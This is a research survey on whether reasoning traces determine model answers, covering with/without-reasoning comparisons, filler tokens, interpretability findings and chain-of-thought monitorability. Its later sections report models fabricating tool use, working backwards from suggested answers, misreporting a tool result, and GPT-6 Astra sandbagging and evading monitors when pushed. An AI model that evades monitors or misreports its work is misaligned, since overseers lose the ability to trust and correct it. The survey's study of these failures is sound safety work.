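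The test can't show when a model commits to an answer. It also passes a model that settles on the right answer to both questions before it writes anything, even if its reasoning has no effect on either answer. Truncation can detect that case, because the answers would stay the same wherever the reasoning was cut. A low rate of flagged pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning determines its answers.

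Arcuschin and colleagues left out OpenAI's thinking models because OpenAI doesn't publish their traces. All three conditions depend only on the yes-or-no answers, so an outsider could still flag pairs in a model whose reasoning is hidden. But without the trace, they couldn't check whether the model had changed its facts or its argument.

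## Closed models with and without reasoning

Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning, like the reversed questions, requires only its final answers. It amounts to the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues with a single cut, before the first sentence of reasoning. Outsiders can run it on a model that hides its reasoning trace, as long as the provider lets them turn reasoning off. But most published comparisons report accuracy with and without reasoning, not how often the two answers match.

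### Matching accuracy and matching answers

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with reasoning and 60 right without it. The two runs could give the same answer on as many as 80 questions, if reasoning never changes a right answer to a wrong one and the model repeats the same wrong answer on the 20 questions it misses both times. They could also agree on as few as 40, if reasoning corrects all 40 wrong answers but changes 20 of the 60 right ones to wrong ones.

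For accuracies p and q, the share of matching answers lies between two limits:

p + q − 1 ≤ share of matching answers ≤ 1 − |p − q|

If p + q is below 1, the lower limit is zero. Because of the upper limit, a 20-point gain in accuracy means reasoning changed at least 20% of the answers. With a small gain, the number of changed answers could still be large or small, as the LogiQA result for Anthropic's 2023 assistant showed. For example, two runs that are each 60% accurate could match on anything from 20% to 100% of questions.

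The match rate also needs a baseline, because a model that samples its words can answer the same question differently in two runs with reasoning. If two such runs differ on 15% of questions, and a run with reasoning differs from one without on 25%, removing the reasoning probably accounts for only about 10 of those 25 points. On multiple-choice tests, chance can also raise the match rate, since two independent random guesses among four options match a quarter of the time. Numerical answers rarely match by luck, so two runs that give the same wrong number are better evidence of a shared source.

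### Changed answers on grade-school math

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, counted changed answers directly, using 100 GSM8K problems and four models, three of them closed. Each model solved every problem step by step, then received it again with an instruction to reply with only the final number. The last column below isn't in the study and comes from applying the two limits above to the other columns.

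| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers that reasoning changed | Possible accuracy without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 54% | 24–68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 27% | 51–95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 26% | 55–93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 98% | 44% | 54–58% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were equally accurate with reasoning, but reasoning changed GPT-5.2's answers twice as often as Claude's. Claude and Gemini could apparently have given about three-quarters of their answers without writing anything first.

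The exact figures are doubtful. An accuracy of 78% is low for such models on grade-school problems, and the same Claude model solved 90.6% of a set of competition problems in a separate test with a reasoning budget of 12,000 tokens. Mehta limited step-by-step replies to 1,024 tokens and used a program that took the last number in a reply when it found no clearly marked answer. A misread reply would probably count as a changed answer. Direct replies were limited to 50 tokens, so they could also be misread if the model began to show its working and reached the limit.

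The study also has no baseline for random variation, even though it sampled the reasoned answers with some randomness and the direct answers with none. Its error margins are too narrow. Mehta gives a 95% interval of 50% to 58% for GPT-5.2, but 100 yes-or-no results would normally give about 44% to 64%. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude is still too large to be chance, but it may partly reflect how well each model followed the format.

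The strangest result comes from a second part of the study, in which each model answered every problem five or 20 times and its most common answer was counted. The share of Claude's reasoned answers that differed from the direct one rose from 27% with one attempt to 89% with five, then fell to 66% with 20. The attempts were separate runs of the same prompt, and the vote came afterwards, so the average share should have stayed about the same, as it roughly did for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several lines of reasoning, but that wouldn't explain the change, because no attempt could affect another.

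A fault in the data is more likely. Claude's accuracy was 74.3% with both five and 20 attempts, which is impossible with exactly 100 problems, so some of its results are probably missing. If the program counted missing answers as different ones, that could have caused the jump. Claude's 27% may be correct, but the series is so unstable that the figure is at best a rough estimate.

### What reasoning adds on other tasks

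Other studies compare only accuracy, but on a wider range of tasks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tests models without search tools on two benchmarks of factual knowledge. SimpleQA questions require a single fact, such as who received a particular award in 2010. FRAMES questions combine several, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

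*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested models' numerical work with about 500 questions on synthetic private-equity spreadsheets. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had models use images and measurements to sort 1,500 telescope alerts into five classes, such as supernova or asteroid.

| Model | Task | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on | Gain in points |
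|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 20.1% | 41.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 14.6% | 64.9% | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA | 15.0% | 22.1% | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | FRAMES | 22.0% | 47.1% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 12.6% | 22.4% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FRAMES | 16.9% | 32.8% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SimpleQA | 23.0% | 25.9% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | FRAMES | 50.4% | 52.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Spreadsheets | 57.7% | 80.4% | 23 |
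| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spreadsheets | 66.7% | 80.2% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | Telescope alerts | 43.7% | 51.1% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Telescope alerts | 48.9% | 60.6% | 12 |

The gains range from 2 to 50 points, and the largest partly reflects a greater willingness to answer. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer only when it was sure. It declined 75% of the FRAMES questions at minimal reasoning and about 20% at low effort. The answers it did give were right 58% of the time at minimal reasoning and 81% at low effort. Reasoning therefore improved its answers, but some of the 50 points come from questions that GPT-5 might have guessed correctly if it had been made to answer. Measuring how often the answers match would also require a choice about how to treat "I don't know". If it counts as an answer, reasoning changed GPT-5's reply on at least 55% of the questions.

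Claude Sonnet 4's tiny gains may have a different cause. For this model, the prompt didn't encourage "I don't know", and it asked for the answer on its own line after the word "Answer:". This let Claude work through the question in the visible reply. If it did, the run without thinking still contained reasoning.

The telescope test has this problem by design. Every model had to write out its evidence, its leading interpretation and an alternative before it chose a class, whether its thinking was on or off. The 7 and 12 points are therefore what hidden reasoning added to a short written explanation, not what reasoning added to a direct answer. The spreadsheet prompt asked for direct, concise answers, but Claude Opus 4.6 still wrote 280 tokens per question with thinking off, compared with 106 for GPT-5.2. Some of that text may have been working, which would fit Claude's smaller gain. (OpenAI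 and Anthropic split text into tokens differently, so the two counts are only roughly comparable.)

Ravnik and colleagues add that providers change several things at once in a "reasoning mode", including how the model samples words and how much it writes. They conclude that they can't attribute the gain to the reasoning itself.

Missing answers can also hide a gain from thinking. The open model Qwen3.5-35B scored 25.5% on the telescope alerts with thinking off and 26.7% with it on, which looks like almost no effect. Judging from the study's standard errors, however, only about 970 of the 1,500 thinking runs produced a readable classification, and about 41% of those were right.

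### Whether easy and recall questions gain less

If closed models settle early on recall questions, as DeepSeek-R1 often did, reasoning should help them less there than on questions that take several steps. Results on SimpleQA, which tests recall, and FRAMES, which requires several steps, mostly support this. All three closed models with a sizable gain on either test gained more on FRAMES. The open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gained 9 and 10 points on FRAMES and lost about half a point on SimpleQA. Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost nothing on either.

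But a prediction that recall needs no reasoning would be wrong for GPT-5, whose accuracy doubled on SimpleQA. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a distinction between two kinds of failure. A model may hold the relevant information but fail to use it in a direct answer, in which case reasoning can help. Or the information may be missing. In their formal version, A is the right answer to a question c, p̂ is the trained model and R̂ is its final reply:

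I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

The function I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that a reply can't contain more information about the right answer than the trained model does, however long the model reasons. It doesn't predict how close a direct answer comes to that limit.

SimpleQA is also a hard test, which GPT-5 mostly failed even with reasoning. The facts in MMLU are much better known, and a model that can recall them instantly has little to gain. Predicting that reasoning adds little on recall questions is therefore different from predicting that it adds little on easy ones. Gains on easy questions have to be small because accuracy can't exceed 100%. On the spreadsheets, for example, the ten model configurations averaged 89% on simple lookups, which made up 37% of the questions. If GPT-5.2 without reasoning was near that average, lookups could have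 supplied only about 4 of the 23 points it gained with reasoning. Most of the gain would then have come from counting, sorting and calculation, where the average ranged from 20% to 54%.

Reasoning may not improve a model's results on commonsense puzzles that people find easy, because the model can be wrong both with and without it. Qwen3-8B was usually wrong both ways on the car-wash question.

### Three minutes of work without reasoning

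A test built around difficulty gives a clearer answer than a comparison of two benchmarks. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) measured how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete without writing any reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarizes their June 2026 paper on this work, *Think Fast*.

They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, the use of software tools, and skills relevant to safety, such as hiding a message in ordinary text. Some questions needed a single-token answer, and others needed longer replies or several rounds of interaction. To keep the models from reasoning before they answered, they wrote a prompt for each benchmark and restricted the output format.

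The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, paper and pencil. Some benchmarks already had measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the time after seeing examples with human times. The second was the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve the question. o3-mini tried each question eight times, and the researchers used the token count from its shortest successful attempt. They dropped any question it never solved.

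For each model, they fitted a curve that relates success to human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log t)))

The 50% time horizon is the t at which this probability is one half, so log t = a/b. For example, a model that solves 73% of the questions that take people one minute and 27% of those that take nine minutes has a horizon of three minutes, which is halfway between one and nine on a logarithmic scale.

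GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes and a token horizon of about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The time horizon doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691) and the token horizon every 437 days (341 to 571). The doubling times changed little when Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis with longer and interactive tasks, with only the questions that had measured human times, and with any single model left out. Within individual subject areas, doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days.

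If the trend continues, the horizon will be about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Even with the slowest doubling time in the interval, it would be almost 10 minutes by 2030. The projection depends on a growth rate that is known only to within a factor of four.

The method follows earlier work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that the horizon for software tasks with reasoning doubled every 182 days. Ward and colleagues note that the trends with and without reasoning separated after GPT-4, and attribute most later progress to written reasoning. But METR used different tasks, and its figure falls inside their interval of 167 to 691 days for the doubling time without reasoning, so it's not certain that the trend without reasoning is slower.

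Three minutes is enough for many ordinary questions. The train question in the first section would take most people about a minute, and GPT-5.5 could probably answer it directly. Most of a long trace would then be unnecessary for the answer. This agrees with the open-model probe results, where early answers were more common on easy questions and in larger models. It also means the share of questions that need a trace should shrink as models improve.

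The measured horizon could be too high, because some questions test recall and a model may have memorized the answers to others. It could also be too low, because restricting the format puts reasoning models in an unfamiliar situation and may lower their scores. Ward and colleagues call their result a lower bound for this second reason, and because a model could conceal reasoning in text that looks harmless. They stress that they measured what models could do without visible reasoning, not whether any model hides its reasoning.

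Memorization is a serious problem for any test of direct answers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of their co-authors, encountered this problem while looking for math problems for earlier experiments. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Greenblatt (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of the problems in MATH, AIME and a related competition without reasoning. It did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which suggests it had seen the answers. He therefore assembled 907 less familiar problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of these without reasoning.

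When the prompt repeated the problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. This is close to GPT-5.5's three minutes, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Greenblatt's problems were all mathematics, his reference group was unusually quick, and Opus 4.5 estimated the times itself.

### Extra tokens with no reasoning in them

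Greenblatt found that filler text now helps some models, although rows of dots didn't help Anthropic's 2023 assistant. He told each model to answer immediately, and compared prompts that had the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem with prompts that had no filler. Repeating the problem worked at least as well as adding the numbers.

| Model | Direct answer | With filler | With problem repeated five times |
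|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain from filler. The kind of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5, which scored 50% with dots and 51% with meaningless Latin. Filler doesn't always help capable models. On generated arithmetic, 100 filler numbers raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53% to 32%.

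A reader suggested that the longer prompt might help only by signaling that the answer should be correct. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. Accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as with the plain prompt. When the prompt included the filler but didn't explain it, accuracy was 50.4%. The extra tokens therefore seem to matter, probably because the model can do useful computation while processing them.

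With normal reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems, so filler closed only about an eighth of the gap. Most of the gain from reasoning on these problems still comes from its content. But the result complicates the idea of post-hoc continuation, because text whose meaning contributes nothing can still give a model more room to compute. A researcher therefore can't assume that padding in a trace has no effect on the answer.

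It also shows that a single direct answer underestimates what a model can do without reasoning. A seven-point difference matters when the gains being compared are as small as Claude Sonnet 4's.

### Reasoning that continues with the switch off

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models often reason in their replies even with reasoning turned off, contrary to what the comparison assumes. The study tested three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on six benchmarks, two each of yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text before each answer contained a step of reasoning, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option, rather than a restatement of the question. On a sample, five human annotators agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time on average.

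| Type of question | Replies with visible reasoning, thinking off | The same, with an instruction to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended math | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Turning off the thinking mode therefore had almost no effect on whether the models reasoned about math problems, because they reasoned in the reply instead. GPT-5.4 was better than the other models at giving only an answer to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but it too wrote out its reasoning on open-ended ones.

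The stricter instruction reduced visible reasoning and, for the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points. The type of answer requested also affected how often Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly with its thinking off. Lei and colleagues gave it a set of numerical multiple-choice questions, then rewrote the same questions in two other formats. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of its replies to the original questions, 90% when it had to produce the number itself, and 37% when it only had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct.

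These figures cast doubt on any comparison that relies only on the switch. If the "off" run contains reasoning, its accuracy is too high, the gain from reasoning looks too small, and the two runs match too often. An outsider might conclude that the model didn't need to reason when it had reasoned both times. Mehta's instruction to give only a number was stricter, but Lei and colleagues used a similar instruction on two open-ended tests, including GSM8K, and most replies still contained reasoning. Mehta's 50-token limit could have cut off such replies, which would then have been counted as changed answers.

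Forcing the format too strictly may make reasoning look more useful than it is, just as being too lenient makes it look less useful. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, Lei and colleagues wrote the start of the reply themselves, up to the opening of an answer box. Compared with thinking off, accuracy fell by 9 points on yes-or-no questions, 18 on multiple choice and 51 on open-ended ones. Some replies contained working inside the box or a corrected answer after it, but the researchers scored only the first box. Part of the loss comes from that rule, and part from models having to commit to an answer before working it out.

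### Models that can't be tested with reasoning off

Outsiders can't compare a model with and without reasoning if its reasoning can't be turned off, as with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling the model to answer immediately doesn't help, because its reasoning is hidden and the user can't check whether the model complied.

The lowest available setting is an imperfect substitute for turning reasoning off. GPT-5's "minimal" level used no reasoning tokens on average in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so it was close to having reasoning off. The lowest setting that Lei and colleagues could use for Gemini 3 Flash was also called "minimal", but it may leave some thinking on. If it does, comparing minimal with high measures the effect of more reasoning rather than the effect of reasoning compared with none. Users can check the number of reasoning tokens on their bill. A count of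 zero rules out hidden reasoning, but the model may still reason in its visible answer.

Most of the evidence therefore concerns models one or two generations old or smaller current ones. In Ward and colleagues' study, models got steadily better at answering directly, so the newest ones can probably answer more questions without reasoning than those in the table of gains. Outsiders can't check this for models that always reason.

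### What a matching answer leaves open

Even a clean comparison gives little evidence about when a reasoning run settles on its answer. A model could answer B to the train question directly and still write a trace like the ten-step one, which switched to D before returning to B. A match shows that the model didn't need the trace to reach its answer, but the trace may still have influenced the run that contained it.

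A changed answer is just as ambiguous. The model might need every step of a 200-step trace, or it might need only the first two, in which case nearly all of the trace could have been written after the answer was settled. The final answer would differ from the direct answer in both cases.

Comparing several levels of reasoning shows roughly where more reasoning stops helping. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES rose by 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort but did not rise further at high effort, which more than doubled the average number of reasoning tokens. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed on any of their tests, even with more than eight times as many tokens. Most of the gain on these questions seems to come from a modest amount of reasoning, as we would expect if the models settle on their answers early.

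But equal accuracy again doesn't mean equal answers. Between low and high effort on SimpleQA, GPT-5's share of wrong answers rose by about 9 points, mainly because models with more time attempted questions they had declined at low effort. Runs at different effort levels are also separate traces, so a low-effort trace isn't the opening of a high-effort one, and a model that expects to stop soon may reason differently from the start.

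A budget for thinking tokens comes closer to cutting the reasoning short, at least on older Gemini models. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the amount of a bail bond. With 256 tokens, the summary of its thinking ended while the model was still planning how to recall the figure, and it replied "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it gave a confident wrong answer. Unlike a cap on output, the smaller budget still produced a reply, but because the model had been told to answer only when sure, "I don't know" reflected its caution and not which answer it was leaning toward.

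Zhao and colleagues had to use an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to find where answers appeared in a trace. On SimpleQA questions it got wrong, the eventual answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. It then kept reappearing, often with made-up supporting details, as if the model had settled early and was defending its answer. The percentages overstate how early the answer appeared at high effort, because those traces were more than eight times as long. Counted in tokens, the wrong answer came about three times later than at low effort. The next-word probes also showed that naming an answer in the text is not the same as settling on it.

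## What developers have measured inside their closed models

Only a closed model's developer can read its hidden states, so outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. Anthropic has published measurements from inside several Claude models since its 2023 truncation test, which did not measure anything inside the model. OpenAI has published tests of its models' raw traces, which outsiders also can't see.

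### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, arrived at particular words. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million "features" stand in for the original's neurons. A feature often has a recognizable meaning, such as Texas, or makes a particular output more likely, such as a number that begins with 8. For each prompt, they computed how strongly the active features influenced one another and the next word, then removed the weak links to produce an "attribution graph". Because the replacement model only approximates the original, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself.

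They applied this to three written calculations. In the first, the model had to find √0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as it had in its written reasoning. In the second, it had to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues say the model may have done some computation that their method missed.

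The third task used the same cosine, multiplied by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when it is about 0.755. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, so it started with the final answer and fitted the working to it. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written working consistently ended at the new one. On the square root, a wrong suggestion led to some second-guessing, but the model always ended at the right answer.

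The cosine example is direct evidence that a closed model can write its reasoning backwards from an answer, but it is only one prompt, and the user supplied the answer. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and say they already had a clear guess about what they would find. Their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it can't be used to estimate how common such reasoning is. Claude 3.5 Haiku also wrote only short working in its reply, with no separate reasoning trace. An outsider could repeat the test with different suggested answers but could not repeat the tracing or the suppression.

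### Answers that formed while the model read the question

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a reasoning model, describes a case where an early answer overrode the written reasoning. On a training problem about the area of a triangle, the model calculated the correct answer, 24, several times in its trace, but it kept writing 48 and finally gave 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". It often happened on problems with a wrong answer key, and in this case training had rewarded the model for answering 48.

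The attribution graph for the answer led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem statement. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to take hidden states as input and describe their content in words. For a token in the problem statement, the oracle's description included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

Here the model seems to have had its answer before the first step, and correct reasoning failed to change it. That resembles the DeepSeek-R1 traces in which the probe's prediction never moved, but the cause was a memorized answer that faulty training had reinforced. A monitor could also have easily spotted the problem in the text, since the model complained about writing 48 by accident. Anthropic traced the answer to its source in only one such transcript, starting from an answer that the model had already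 given. For other such transcripts, it reported only features related to emotion, such as panic and frustration. It therefore can't say how often a feature like "say 48" is active early and is then overridden by the reasoning. Anthropic did not see this distressed behavior in ordinary pilot use.

In a second case, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem, but Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Anthropic first suspected deliberate deception. The attribution graph suggested instead that the model had computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output when the model wrote its reply. Features related to deception did become active after the model had written the number. This is also a single example.

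The third case concerns the language of a reply rather than an answer. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written in English. Anthropic ran its oracle on every token of five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the descriptions for language names. The language of the eventual reply appeared long before the model used it, and more often than other languages. In one message, about drinking vodka at 3 AM, Russian appeared in the descriptions by the sixth word.

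An oracle built from a capable language model could infer "Russian" from the wording alone, much as a large probe can work out an answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. In the vodka example, a separate feature for Russia became active at the same word, which makes that explanation less likely. But Anthropic chose the five transcripts because the language had switched, so they don't show how often the model represents another language and still replies in English.

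### Reading the steps between question and answer

Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. The study introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that Li and colleagues used on open models. Before it converts an earlier layer's hidden states into word scores, the Jacobian lens translates them into the last layer's form, using a matrix J for each layer ℓ:

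J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

reading = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the last layer's state at the same token or a later one, and W is the matrix that turns last-layer states into word scores. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The reading gives the words that a hidden state tends to make the model write, now or later. But in the last few layers it switches to the next word, the signal that Han and colleagues found in their probes.

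To test whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers swapped one for another. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Let v_spider and v_ant be the lens's vectors for the two words. If the hidden state contains 5 units of the first and 1 of the second, the swap gives

new state = h − 4 v_spider + 4 v_ant

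and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The model then answers 6. On 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also built a probe for each unstated concept by subtracting average hidden states, as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". They split each probe's direction into the part that a few lens vectors can express, roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. They then repeated the swap with each part.

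| What the researchers swapped | Expected new answer, 90 questions |
|---|---|
| The lens's own vectors | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

Most of the information such a probe reads therefore had little effect on the answer. A probe could score well on Claude by reading that information, so its accuracy would not show whether the model used what the probe read.

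A concept that the lens finds may play no role in the task. The researchers gave the model eight passages, each in a different language, without naming the languages. The language's name appeared in the readings equally often whether the model had to name it, use it to answer another question, continue the passage or spot a sentence in a different language. Swapping the concept of Spanish for French changed the answer when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

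Two examples show answers forming without any written working. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Researchers also told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven". A closed model can compute an answer while writing about something else, at least when told to and when the arithmetic is easy.

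The timing in these experiments is either the order of layers within one forward pass or planning a few words ahead. For example, at the start of a line of verse the lens showed the rhyme "fight", and replacing it with "light" changed both the rhyme and the word before it. A reasoning trace can run for thousands of forward passes, and finding that a result forms between two layers doesn't show how many of those passes come after the model reaches its answer. The lens may also work poorly for tracking numerical answers through a trace, because it can detect only single-token concepts and swaps of number words often failed.

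### What OpenAI reports from raw traces

OpenAI's published tests ask whether a monitor can detect misbehavior by reading a model's raw trace. The company's main study, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues (2025), introduced three kinds of test. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which applies them to an open model from Google, describes them as follows:

- Researchers change something in the input, check whether the model's behavior changes, and ask whether a monitor can infer the matching change in its reasoning.
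- The model solves problems that have only a limited set of solution paths, so the researchers know what a trace should mention.
- The model answers questions whose answers have a known property, and monitors look for evidence that the model used it.

Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. This is compatible with the finding that much of a long trace can come after the commitment point. Suppose the train question came with a note that a professor prefers D, and a model wrote in its first step that it would trust the professor, then added 19 steps of arithmetic in support of D. A monitor would catch the influence in the first step, so the trace would score well for monitorability even though the other 19 steps came after the decision.

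A monitorability score can also be high because the model needed little reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility (whether a person can follow the trace) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer), and separates both from faithfulness. If a model needs no written reasoning to answer a question, a trace written entirely after the decision could still get the highest coverage score.

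OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The overview gives no figures or numbers of examples for these findings.

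Astra's drop in monitorability does not seem to be limited to tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from Astra's system card in which OpenAI reports decreases on its standard evaluations and separates tests with and without such pressure. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes another passage, which puts Astra significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths". If that compares outputs of similar length, shorter traces alone can't explain the drop.

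None of this measures when Astra settles on an answer. A monitor could find less either because the model needs less written reasoning or because it reasons in its trace but omits the incriminating part. OpenAI says it found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The model could do such tasks without writing out its reasoning, as GPT-5.5 did on questions that take people about three minutes.

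### No answer probe along a whole trace

In these publications, no developer reported running an answer probe along whole reasoning traces, as Boppana and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The closest evidence is Anthropic's two cases of early answers in Opus 4.6, one in a math transcript and one in a tool call. Both companies could train such a probe, cut the same traces short to force answers, and publish how often the probe's answers match the forced ones. They may already have made this comparison privately.

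Outsiders can't repeat any of the internal measurements on Claude or check OpenAI's scores against Astra's raw traces. They can try the methods on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small Jacobian-lens example on one. This tests the method but not the results for Claude. Outsiders also can't look for counterexamples among the transcripts a developer left out, and Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases a biased sample.

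Outsiders also cannot assume that closed models work like the open ones they have probed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Extra computation before each token could let a model settle more of its answer before writing anything. The experts Fortune describes feared that other companies would extend the design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, but they did not necessarily blame it for Astra's lower monitorability.
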